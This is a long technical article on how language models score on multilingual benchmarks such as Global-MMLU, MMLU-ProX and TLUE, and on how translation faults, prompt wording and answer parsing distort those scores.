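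*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the two-by-two design on a multiple-choice benchmark. The study covered ten of the 42 languages in Global-MMLU, a translation of MMLU, and gave the models no worked examples. The question was always in the language being tested, while the instruction was either in English or in a Google translation. One English version also told the model to translate the question before answering. A "strategic" instruction, which asked the model to plan its approach first, was also tested in both English and translation. The table gives accuracy for six of the languages.

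| Instruction | Yoruba | Swahili | Sinhala | Bengali | Korean | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, translated | 45.2% | 75.5% | 75.3% | 83.1% | 36.7% | 89.4% |
| Plain, English | 64.4% | 79.6% | 80.8% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 89.3% |
| English, translate first | 64.0% | 81.0% | 82.7% | 85.8% | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| Strategic, translated | 46.4% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 77.6% | 86.5% |
| Strategic, English | 63.5% | 80.9% | 81.1% | 87.1% | 86.4% | 89.5% |

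The model was most likely DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking mode on. The paper's caption names Llama-3.3-70B, but the averages are much closer to the paper's other DeepSeek results.

In Yoruba, the English instruction raised the score by 19 points, and telling the model to translate first added nothing more. In Swahili and Sinhala, translating first added another one or two points. In Spanish, neither instruction made a difference. So in Yoruba at least, most of the benefit that people attribute to translation came from the English instruction alone.

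Korean is the outlier, and its 50-point gap probably comes from a fault in the plain Korean instruction or in the way the scorer read the replies. Wu and colleagues suggest a severe shortage of Korean in the training data, but their own table makes that very unlikely. The model scored 77.6% on the same Korean questions with the strategic instruction in Korean and 86.6% with the plain one in English, so it could read them well enough. The plain instruction required a last line of the form "Answer" and a letter, and machine translation could have garbled it. Testing Korean instructions with English questions would have exposed the fault.

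Korean also distorts the average. Translating first beats the plain translated instruction by 8.6 points across all ten languages, but by only 3.9 points when Korean is excluded.

The table also shows that changing the instruction affected some scores much more when the instructions were translated, though Wu and colleagues don't discuss this. With English instructions, switching from the plain to the strategic version changed the score by at most 1.7 points in any of the ten languages. With translated instructions, the same switch lowered the Bengali score by 11.8 points and the Swahili score by 10.3, and raised the Korean score by 40.9. Either the model is more sensitive to wording in these languages, or machine translation damaged some of the instructions. Both are reasons to test at least two translated instructions and have a speaker of the language check each one.

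Translating first also makes some correct answers wrong. In the main experiment, which used a different selection of items, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 39.0% of the Yoruba items correctly with the translated instruction and 61.6% when it translated first. At least one of the two prompts succeeded on 72.8%, so both succeeded on 27.8% (39.0 + 61.6 − 72.8). Translating first therefore gained 33.8% of the items and lost 11.2%, which is more than a quarter of those answered correctly with the translated instruction. Some of those correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, but the two prompts are still far from interchangeable for a user who writes in Yoruba. In Chinese, translating first gained 4.1% of the items and lost 4.5%.

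Earlier researchers found that answering in the original language can be better for questions about local culture. Wu and colleagues saw no sign of this in Yoruba, where translating first raised scores by 22.4 points on items labelled as culturally sensitive and by 17.4 points on the rest. This is weak evidence against the earlier finding because Global-MMLU consists of questions translated from an American-centred test, and the culturally sensitive ones are rarely about the culture of Yoruba speakers.

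Asking the model to decide whether to translate worked slightly worse than always translating (82.8% against 84.0% on average). A small classifier that chose between the answers produced with and without translation beat always translating by 0.6 points, but this required running every item twice.

It makes sense for a benchmark report to publish two scores, one with the whole prompt in the language being tested and one with only the instruction in English. The first is closer to what a Yoruba speaker gets from the model, and the second shows how much more the model can do with the same question.

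### How large the loss was in 2025

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures. It translates MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions into 28 languages, with the same 11,829 questions in each. A language model did most of the translating, and professional translators checked samples. The results in this table are from the May 2025 version, in which the prompts included five worked examples and the models wrote out their reasoning.

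| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 71.9% | 65.0% | 53.4% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 75.0% | 67.3% | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.6% | 63.4% | 53.7% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 80.7% | 70.8% | 46.4% | 49.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.7% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 31.6% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.8% | 46.4% | 17.9% | 25.7% | 26.1% |

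Xuan and colleagues report gaps of up to 24.3 points between languages, comparing the best model for each language. The gap within a single model can be far larger. Qwen3-235B scored 43.8 points lower in Wolof than in English. A good English score also did not reliably predict scores in other languages, since four of these models were within about a point of one another in English but more than 20 points apart in Wolof.

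Some of the scores clearly measure more than ability in the language. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English and 70.6% in Serbian, which is not a fair comparison of its ability in the two. InternLM3-8B scored 0.6% in Yoruba, where random guessing would score about 10%, so it almost certainly was not giving readable answers.

Worked examples also had some very large effects. In Russian, Qwen3-32B scored 68.0% with examples and about 25% without them, a difference of 43.2 points. Russian is not a low-resource language, so the examples probably helped by showing the model the expected reply format. In Wolof, the same model scored about 2% without examples, which is below guessing, and 24 points more with them. An evaluator who tested only without examples would have attributed both low scores to the language.

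*LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment on a language with even less text. Native speakers translated 500 MMLU questions into Giriama, a Bantu language of coastal Kenya. The experiment also covered Latvian. Without worked examples, OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama. Llama-3.3-70B scored 41% in Giriama, not very far above the 25% expected from guessing. With 500 questions, o1's Giriama score has a standard error of about 2 points, so its 22-point drop from English is real. The 4-point drop in Latvian could be chance, and a paired comparison would be needed to tell.

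A few of the lost points have little to do with how well the model knows Giriama. One item is about a nursery rhyme and the type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492. The answer is "blue" because it rhymes with "1492" in English, but nothing rhymes in the Giriama version.

### Scores in 2026

Laboratories now report much higher averages. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports average scores on Global-MMLU of 94.0% for Fable 5.1, 92.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The averages cover 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and each score comes from one run with reasoning allowed at the highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, an independent test in 16 languages, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 93.2%.

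These averages are about as high as o1's English score on Etori and colleagues' questions. The questions and settings differ, but the change since early 2025 is clearly large.

Anyone who wants to know how a model does in Yoruba needs its Yoruba score, because an average over many languages can hide a low score in one of them. If 41 languages scored 95% and the last one 53%, the average would still be 94.0%.

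Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports Global-MMLU scores by language for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, as percentages of each model's English score. The 2025 edition used a professional translation of MMLU into 14 languages. Claude Opus 4 reached 89.5% of its English score in Swahili and 78.9% in Yoruba, while the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 64.7% and 46.1%. In a later edition, five models scored between 52.7% and 80.3% of their English scores in Yoruba.

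Scores reported as a percentage of the English score make a model look better than it is, because guessing alone earns part of that percentage. A model that scores 80% in English would still get about 25% by guessing in a language it can't read, which is 31% of its English score. If Haiku 3.5 had scored 80% in English, its 46.1% would mean an accuracy of 37% in Yoruba, 12 points above guessing. Reporting raw accuracies avoids this problem.

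Wu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V3.1 are a useful reference point for open-weight models. The model's Swahili score was within about ten points of its Spanish score. Its Yoruba score was 25 points below Spanish with an English instruction and 44 points below without one. DeepSeek released the model in 2025, so newer open-weight models may well do better.

Researchers have neglected the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models. Wu, Xuan, Etori, Mondshine and their colleagues concentrated on instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show whether instruction tuning narrows the language gap, widens it or leaves it unchanged.

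### Why the score falls

Four explanations are common, and they are easy to confuse because they tend to apply to the same languages.

The simplest explanation for a low score is a lack of training text. Mondshine and colleagues note that only 7% of GPT-3's training tokens were not in English. They used GPT-3's data to sort languages into high-resource and low-resource groups, because developers had not published equivalent figures for the models under test. The high-resource languages averaged 1,240 million tokens each and the low-resource ones about 5 million. On three of the four tasks, languages with more text generally did better, even when each language was given its best prompt. On the sentence-judging task, however, the two highest scores were in Swahili and Bulgarian, both in the low-resource group.

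A larger model can partly make up for the shortage of training data. Xuan and colleagues found that when Qwen3 went from 4 to 32 billion parameters, its score rose from 59.2% to 71.8% in English and from 5.6% to 26.1% in Wolof. Random guessing among the ten options would score about 10%, so some of the Wolof gain must come from the larger model giving a usable answer more often.

Word splitting is a second explanation. A tokenizer trained mostly on English text keeps common English words whole and breaks up words from other languages. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and an Amharic character takes three. If the tokenizer splits Amharic into single bytes, a five-character word becomes 15 tokens. The model then has to assemble the meaning from fragments, and its reply may hit the length limit before the answer line.

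There is less evidence that splitting lowers accuracy by much. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model scored 19 points higher with the plain English instruction than with the plain Yoruba one, although the Yoruba question was the same and was split the same way. The splitting of the question therefore can't explain the gap, but the splitting of the Yoruba instruction, or of reasoning written in Yoruba, still could. Counting tokens per item in each language and rerunning unfinished replies with a higher limit would at least rule out lower scores caused by replies being cut off.

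A model may also fail to understand the question. Llama 2's large losses on Belebele's reading passages are good evidence for this. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) translated the text into English for the model. Llama 3.1 8B judged 24.7% of Greek claims correctly in Greek and 64.2% after GPT-4o-mini had translated them. Translation raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score by only about 4 points. Shah counted only claims for which the right verdict was "Refuted", so Llama could have gained as much just by rejecting more claims in English.

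Finally, a model may understand the question and know the answer, yet fail to connect the two outside English. The 19-point difference in Yoruba fits this explanation, since the model understood the question well enough to answer it once the instruction was in English. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 add some support. They share a base model, but R1 had further training to reason at length. On MMLU-ProX they score the same in English, but R1 is 11.6 points ahead in Swahili and 9.3 in Yoruba. The extra reasoning apparently helped R1 use knowledge that both models had. It doesn't always help, since turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode lowered its Yoruba score from 25.7% to 18.8%.

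An evaluator can find out which explanation applies to a particular model by giving it the same items in four forms, each requiring a little more than the one before.

| Form of the item | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Original English | know the answer |
| Yoruba version, put back into English by a person or another program | know the answer, in spite of anything lost in translation |
| Yoruba version, with an order to translate it first | also understand Yoruba |
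| Yoruba version, with instruction and reasoning in Yoruba | also reach the knowledge from Yoruba and reply in it |

A drop from one row to the next shows where the model lost points. Wu and colleagues' Yoruba scores, 64.0% and 45.2%, fill the last two rows. They give no English score, but the model's 89% in Spanish is a reasonable stand-in for the top row. By that estimate, the model lost about 25 points before it had to answer in Yoruba. Without the second row, nobody can tell how many of those points it lost by misreading good Yoruba and how many it lost to errors in the questions themselves.

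## How to check that the translation is not the cause

Translating a benchmark can make an item harder, easier or impossible to answer. If it does, a low score on a Yoruba version is poor evidence of how well the model reads Yoruba.

### How a translation changes the item

Some MMLU items describe two short scenes and ask whether the narrator did something clearly wrong in each. The four options are the four possible combinations. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, show what the translation program DeepL did to two of the options in one such item:

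| English option | Slovenian option |
|---|---|
| Not wrong, Wrong | Ni napačno, ni napačno |
| Not wrong, Not wrong | Ni napačno, ni napačno |

Two of the four Slovenian options mean "not wrong, not wrong". If that is the correct combination, a model that judges both scenes correctly must choose between two identical options and will lose the point half the time. If the correct combination is "Not wrong, Wrong", that option is missing from the translation. If the correct answer is one of the other two options, the item becomes easier, because a careful test-taker can rule out both copies.

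Translation can also distort technical terms. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) lists errors from existing Ukrainian versions of MMLU. An "aquatic" organism became a "watery" one, a long lifespan became a long life cycle, and the Roman numeral in the option "Only I" became the pronoun "I". One source of these examples was Global-MMLU, the benchmark Wu and colleagues used for their Yoruba scores. Its developers translated questions and answers separately, and people corrected only about a fifth of the machine-translated text.

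A translation's grammar can give the answer away. WinoGrande is a test in which the model decides which of two nouns fills a blank. In one item, a girl eats more meat than beans because the blank "made her full". *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) reports that the machine translation used a singular verb, so only "meat" fits grammatically and the model can answer without common sense. The paper's human translation says the girl "became full from" the blank, which works with either noun.

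Some items depend on knowledge of one culture even when they are translated correctly. Another WinoGrande item requires knowing that cacti are common in desert yards but not in city yards. Ojastu and colleagues replaced the city with the Estonian mainland, the desert with an island, and the cactus with a juniper. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) cite an estimate that 28% of MMLU questions need culturally sensitive knowledge. They avoided the problem by building a benchmark from Estonian sources, such as school exams and a board game. Such a test suits Estonian speakers better, but it can't measure a gap between languages because it has no English version.

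Adapting items causes a milder form of the same problem. Ojastu and colleagues adapted 53 of the 1,767 WinoGrande items and repaired 89 that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer key in English. If an evaluator compares the repaired Estonian items with the unrepaired English ones, the gap will look smaller than it is. The evaluator should leave out the adapted and repaired items or make the same repairs in English.

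Thellmann and colleagues estimated how much translation errors lower scores. They had language models mark the errors in 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, then compared the marks with the answers of eight instruction-tuned models. The models were 6 to 8 points less likely to answer correctly when an item contained an error, after allowing for whether they had solved it in English. With GPT-5.2 as the marker, 63% of the translated observations contained an error, and multiplying that share by the 6.76-point drop per error gives an average loss of about 4.3 points. Removing the estimated effect of the errors hardly changed the models' ranking. The 4.3 points are a rough figure, because the result is a correlation and GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were, but they are larger than many reported gaps between languages.

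### What speakers of the language can find

As with paraphrases, the most direct check is to have people answer the translated items without seeing the answer key. Native speakers will also notice odd wording, giveaways and cultural assumptions that comparing scores would not explain. Two members of Ojastu and colleagues' team answered the whole Estonian test this way and agreed with the key on 95% and 92% of the items. One marked 22 items as undecidable and the other marked 106, but only eight items were marked by both, so a single reviewer is not enough.

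A reviewer who checks a random sample can also estimate an upper limit on the fault rate. If the reviewer finds no faults in 100 items, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The review can't show how much the faults lower a model's score, because models sometimes answer a faulty item correctly. For example, MGSM is a set of 250 GSM8K problems professionally translated into ten languages. The German version of one problem has "Thursday" where the English has "Tuesday", which technically makes it invalid. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that most models solved it anyway.

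Automatic checks do not replace review by people who speak the language. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) traces the only two 0% scores in its experiment, for Bengali and Chinese on one round of questions, to a translation defect. A simple numeric check found only part of the problem, and two other detectors flagged good translations as often as damaged ones.

### Comparing with a human translation

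An evaluator can measure how much the choice of translator matters by running each model on human and machine translations of the same subset of items. If the scores match, the machine translation probably isn't responsible for the gap with English. If they differ, translation affects the score, but the comparison doesn't show which version is the fairer test.

Human translations contain errors too. Peter and colleagues found that the German version of MGSM dropped the "not" from a question about girls who are *not* in the scouts, and changed an instruction to round prices to the nearest dollar into one to round up.

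### Running the same procedure in a high-resource language

The next control is to translate the English items with the same program into a language that the model knows well, such as Spanish or French, and test the model with the same prompt and scorer. A large drop in score from English suggests that the procedure is causing the loss.

Although humans translated MGSM, checking it revealed faults that had lowered GPT-5's French score. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. It is very unlikely to be better at Swahili than French, so the gap pointed to a fault in the French test. Peter and colleagues found that the scorer misread numbers written in the French style, such as "2.000" for two thousand, and that some questions contained errors. Fixing the scoring raised the French score to 90.0%. Correcting the questions as well raised it to 98.4%, compared with 99.6%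 for the corrected English version.

Their method of correction probably makes the remaining gap look a little too small. They took the questions that most strong models failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and repeated the process if models still couldn't solve them. This removes translation errors, but it can also remove questions that were translated correctly and were hard for models in that language.

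A good result in Spanish rules out the prompt, the scorer and the handling of the options as causes of a low score in Yoruba. The Yoruba translation could still be the cause, because a program that translates well into Spanish may translate badly into Yoruba.

### Translating back into English and testing again

Back-translation means putting the translated item back into English. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024) suggests back-translating the questions that a model answers differently in the two languages, then asking the model the new English versions. If its answer to a new version differs from its answer to the original English, the translation is the likely cause.

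The results are easiest to read item by item. These are the cases for items that the model answered correctly in the original English:

| Yoruba | Back-translated English | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | no sign of a problem |
| wrong | right | the content survived, and the model lost the answer in Yoruba |
| wrong | wrong | one of the two translations damaged the item |
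| right | wrong | the translation back into English damaged it |

If accuracy recovers when the Yoruba questions are translated back into English, the Yoruba version must have kept most of the content needed to answer them. If it doesn't recover, the loss could come from either translation, and a Yoruba speaker has to read the failed items to find out which. Running the original English questions twice shows how many answers change by chance.

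The translation may still be faulty even if the score recovers, because translating the questions back into English can hide errors. The singular Estonian verb that gave away "meat" becomes "made" in English, which fits both nouns, so the clue disappears. A translation program may also repair a clumsy sentence by inferring the intended meaning, especially if its training data included the original benchmark. The two identical Slovenian options, however, would still be identical in English.

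Many benchmark builders use back-translation without testing the model again. For *μ²-Bench* (2026), people compared the back-translated questions with the originals and had the faulty ones translated again until the meanings matched. They caught a Chinese question about someone's biggest fear that had become "biggest fear of death", which gave away the answer. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) instead computes the similarity between the original and back-translated texts, and reports an average information loss below 2%. That is weaker evidence, because a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a long question while barely changing its text.

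*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) measured how many errors such a comparison misses. The experiment translated 3,000 passages from Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English and back, then ranked them by how poorly the back-translation matched the original. Reviewing the worst 20% would have caught only 67.1% of the major errors, even though the sample contained unusually many risky passages, which made the errors easier to rank. A score that used no back-translation caught 71.0%.

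### Pipelines for translating a benchmark

A better translation procedure leaves fewer errors to check for. Yukhymenko and colleagues' pipeline translates the question and options together so that their grammar matches. In its simpler version, a language model writes several translations and then combines their best parts. In the more thorough version, a judge ranks the candidates several times, with each candidate appearing once in every position, and then corrects the winner. With five candidates, this takes 11 model calls per item, versus six for the simpler version. Rotating the candidates reduces the judge's preference for certain positions but doesn't remove it, and the candidate shown second still got the best average rank.

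For Ukrainian MMLU, another model rated the new translation better than Global-MMLU's on 8,750 items and worse on 2,016. Averaged over several languages, small models also scored 0.9 points higher on the new translations of MMLU and 3.4 points higher on those of WinoGrande. Yukhymenko and colleagues take the higher scores as further evidence of quality. But a translation that gives away answers also raises scores, so the scores are weak evidence on their own. The WinoGrande gain is more convincing because they had removed grammatical clues to the answers there. Their printed Ukrainian example, for instance, shows the verb with all four of its possible endings.

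The new Bulgarian translations can be compared with earlier ones made with the help of professional translators. On average, the four models scored about 2.5 points higher with the earlier version on WinoGrande and 0.8 higher on MMLU. But they scored about 2.5 points lower with it on ARC-Challenge and 1.7 lower on HellaSwag, so the scores alone don't show which translation is better.

### Twenty-five models in fourteen languages

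*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison. It tested decision models, which are language models trained further to give a probability for each option. Other software uses these probabilities, for example to pick a tool or block a harmful request. Because the models don't write their answers, unreadable responses can't explain a low score.

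The 25 open-weight models had 26 to 57 billion parameters. Thirteen were built on Gemma 4, eight on Qwen3.8, two on Qwen3.5 and two on a combination of Gemma and Qwen models. The tasks ranged from school knowledge to detecting toxic language. Du and colleagues used up to 100 items for each benchmark in each language. They removed items with duplicate options, then compared each language with English on matched items. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost on average.

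| Language | All models, all items | All models, human-translated items | Gemma 4 models, all items | Qwen3.8 models, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 7.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 15.4 |
| Swahili | 7.3 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Thai | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Hindi | 4.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Arabic | 4.1 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Vietnamese | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Indonesian | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
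| Chinese | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| French | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Spanish | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| German | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Malay | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Every model lost accuracy in every language, by 3.5 points on average. The loss depended heavily on the task, averaging 8.3 points on MMLU and almost nothing on sorting texts by topic. The models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. The same confidence threshold gave 95% correct answers in English and 90% in Tamil.

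Comparing models can help check the translation, as the Tamil results show. All 25 models answered the same Tamil items, but the eight Qwen3.8 models lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Badly translated items would have hurt every model, so most of the Qwen3.8 loss must come from the models. Du and colleagues found the same weakness before the extra training, when Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points in Tamil and Gemma 4 lost 3.9. When they trained Qwen3.8 themselves, replacing 2,000 of the 24,000 English training items with Tamil ones cut the loss from 19.6 points to 13.9, and replacing 8,000 cut it to 11.9.

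The smaller losses are harder to interpret, because the choice of translator affected the scores. Du and colleagues had a language model translate items from Belebele and XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. All 25 models then answered the items in English, in the benchmark's human translation and in the machine translation.

| Benchmark | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
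|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI, 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The models scored higher with the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On Belebele, the average gap with English shrank from 4.7 points to 1.1. The gap for Tamil shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2, while German had hardly any gap to begin with.

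Du and colleagues conclude that translations by language models understate the gap, plausibly because they stay close to the English and are easier for models to read than human translations. That may well be right, but the scores alone don't prove it. The human translations could also contain more mistakes, as MGSM's did, which would explain part of the larger gap. Having native speakers answer both versions would help separate the two explanations. The test covered only two benchmarks and one translating model.

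Ojastu and colleagues found the opposite in Estonian, where models scored notably lower on translations by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than on the human version. Up to 15.2% of the comparable items had lost their original meaning in machine translation. WinoGrande depends on small grammatical details that are easy to break, and the human version also contained the repaired items, so the two results don't contradict each other. A translation can make the measured gap between languages too large or too small, depending on the benchmark and the translator.

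### When the translator shares a style with the model

A translation can also favour one model over another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained existing models to reason in Greek and tested them on GSM8K problems. A language model translated about 1,100 problems, and another 250 already had a human translation. The translating model came from the same commercial family as the models that wrote the Greek reasoning for the training data.

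| Model | Human-translated problems | Machine-translated problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.6% | 90.7% | −4.9 |
| Trained on a selection of the reasoning examples | 94.0% | 95.1% | +1.1 |
| Trained on all the reasoning examples | 93.6% | 95.3% | +1.7 |
| The same, then on examples without reasoning too | 87.6% | 90.4% | +2.8 |

The original model did worse on the machine-translated set, while all three trained models did better on it. The two columns contain different problems, so one set may be harder, but that can't explain why the models differed in which set they did better on. Kirouane and Petrocheilos' explanation is that the trained models had adapted to the translator's style of Greek. Searching the training data for the test questions wouldn't reveal this advantage, because the questions were new.

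The conclusion depends on which translation is used. On the machine-translated problems, the best trained model beat the original by 4.6 points, which suggested that training helped. On the human-translated problems, the original beat the best trained model by 1.6 points. That gap is only four problems out of 250, too small to show that training did harm, but it provides no evidence that training helped.

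An evaluator who must translate with a language model should pick one from a family that includes none of the tested models and generated none of their training data. This isn't always possible, because developers often don't disclose where their training data came from. Translating a few hundred items with a second, unrelated model shows whether the tested models' ranking depends on the translator.

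## How to interpret accuracy near or below chance

Random guessing scores about 25% on four-option items, but a model can get the same score in other ways. The scorer may fail to parse most of its answers, or the model may pick the same letter every time. So when a prompt lowers a score to chance level, the model may still be able to answer the questions.

### How different models get the same score

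If unreadable responses earn nothing, accuracy is the product of two quantities:

accuracy = valid-answer rate × accuracy among valid answers

Suppose a model answers 70% of items correctly, but a new prompt makes half of its responses unreadable. If it is still right on 70% of the readable ones and the unreadable ones count as wrong, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

A model that always answers "A" gets a score equal to the share of items whose correct answer is A. Its score will change if a new sample has a different share of these items.

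| Behaviour on 500 four-option items | Readable answers | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among the options | 500 | about 125 | about 25% |
| Always answers "A", the key of 110 items | 500 | 110 | 22% |
| Is right on 70% of its readable answers, but few are readable | 175 | about 123 | about 25% |

### How far guessing strays from chance level

The number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution, so the accuracy of a guesser has this standard deviation:

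standard deviation = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of a random guesser's accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the chance level and *n* is the number of items. With 500 four-option items, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, and 95% of guessers would score between about 21% and 29%. This range is wider for the 198 items of GPQA Diamond (19% to 31%) and much narrower for the full MMLU test set (24.3% to 25.7%).

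A score inside the band is consistent with guessing but doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability. A model that knows the answers to 5% of the items and guesses the rest has an expected score of 28.75%, which is inside the band for 500 items. The third model in the table also scores inside the band.

The band around chance applies to a single prompt chosen in advance. If an evaluator tries several prompts and reports the best score, the fair comparison is with the best score from the same number of random guessers, as Yauney and Mimno (2024) point out in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*. On 500 four-option items, one guesser has about a 0.6% chance of scoring 30% or more, while the best of ten independent guessers has about a 6% chance.

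Yauney and Mimno tested six models with about 7 billion parameters on 16 small tasks, trying up to 200 sets of worked examples per task. The best set beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those, it did not beat the best score expected from the same number of random guessers.

If ten guessers each answered 500 four-option questions at random, the lowest of their scores would average about 22%. Ten prompts given to one model produce many of the same answers, so the model's scores should vary less than those of ten independent guessers.

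### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, changed only the option labels and the matching words in the instruction. They gave 20 instruction-tuned models the MMLU questions with options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV, and told the models to respond with only the label. The prompts included no worked examples, and a response counted as correct only if it exactly matched the correct label.

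The models averaged 42.2% when the answer options were labelled with letters, 63.1% with numbers and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Five models scored below 25% with letters and ten with Roman numerals, but none did with numbers. The smaller Phi-3 model scored 64.4% with numbers and 0.03% with letters. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so a loss of knowledge alone would not explain the 0.03%.

How often the models gave an allowed label explains the scores. Lim and Lim counted this on MMLU-Pro and found that 99% of responses were valid when options were labeled with numbers, 51% with letters and 44% with Roman numerals. In the table below, accuracy among valid answers is the lettered score divided by the valid-answer rate.

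| Model, on MMLU-Pro | Score with letters | Valid with letters | Accuracy among valid | Score with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.9% | 7.1% | 56% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 15.0% | 56% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.3% | 32.2% | 79% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.5% | 97.0% | 54% | 48.8% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43.7% | 96.3% | 45% | 44.9% |

The two models that nearly always gave a valid letter did about as well with letters as with numbers. The other three scored less than half as much with letters, but their valid letter answers were more accurate than their numbered answers. This is probably because they gave a bare letter more often on easy items, not because letters improved their reasoning. If so, 79% overstates what Llama-3.1-70B could do on the whole benchmark. Accuracy among valid answers can help find the cause of a low score, but it is not a corrected score.

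Most of the invalid responses to lettered items were numerals. When Lim and Lim also accepted numerals, Llama-3.1-8B's valid-answer rate rose from 15% to 91% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 7% to 97%. They didn't report how often the numeral matched the correct option, so it isn't clear how much accepting numerals would raise accuracy.

In another experiment, Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. A model that obeyed the instruction would score about 25% by guessing. The 17 models averaged 23.3% with numbers, 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim interpret the low scores as a failure to follow a simple instruction. If the chosen letters were unrelated to the key, a score of 13.9% means that about 56% of the responses were valid. Some of the others may have been reasonable objections that the options were missing, which exact matching would also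 mark wrong.

Three worked examples did not reliably solve the problem. The average valid-answer rate for letter labels on MMLU-Pro rose from 51% to 58%, a statistically insignificant change, although Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 16% to 71%. Lim and Lim also compared five instruction-tuned models with their base versions, with and without examples. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only five.

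Exact matching is the main limit on what these results show. Lim and Lim also compressed the models to 4 bits per parameter so that most would fit on one graphics card, and this may have made the models' answers less reliable. They tested the models with 70 billion or more parameters on only 5% of the items. The experiment is good evidence that many compressed open models give the wrong kind of label, but weak evidence of how much they know.

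### Why strong models scored below 25% in Tibetan

Tibetan has about seven million speakers and, according to *Towards the Roof of the World* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), almost no labelled data for training models. *TLUE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes 11,528 four-option questions translated into Tibetan from a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first translation, and Tibetan experts revised it twice.

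Without worked examples, GPT-4o scored 16.0%, DeepSeek-R1 15.7% and Qwen2.5-72B 7.3%. A model that couldn't read Tibetan at all would still score about 25% if it guessed a letter every time. With this many items, 95% of models guessing this way would score between 24.2% and 25.8%. Gao and colleagues take most models' below-chance scores as a sign of how hard Tibetan is for them, but that difficulty alone can't easily explain the scores. Bad translations can't easily explain them either, because an unanswerable question also leaves a model guessing.

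The scoring rule explains most of the low accuracy. The stricter of Gao and colleagues' two rules accepts a response only if it contains exactly one of the letters A to D. A response that rejects A and then chooses B therefore counts as no answer. So does one that repeats the question with all its options, as GPT-3.5 did, or one that recommends consulting a textbook, as GPT-4o did.

Gao and colleagues published the share of readable responses for four models under this rule. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the expected score if a random guess replaced every unreadable response.

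| Model | Readable | Accuracy | Accuracy among readable | Expected score with guesses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.0% | 29.5% | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% | 15.7% | 43.8% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 16.0% | 30.9% | 28.1% |
| o1-mini | 22.7% | 6.1% | 27.4% | 25.5% |

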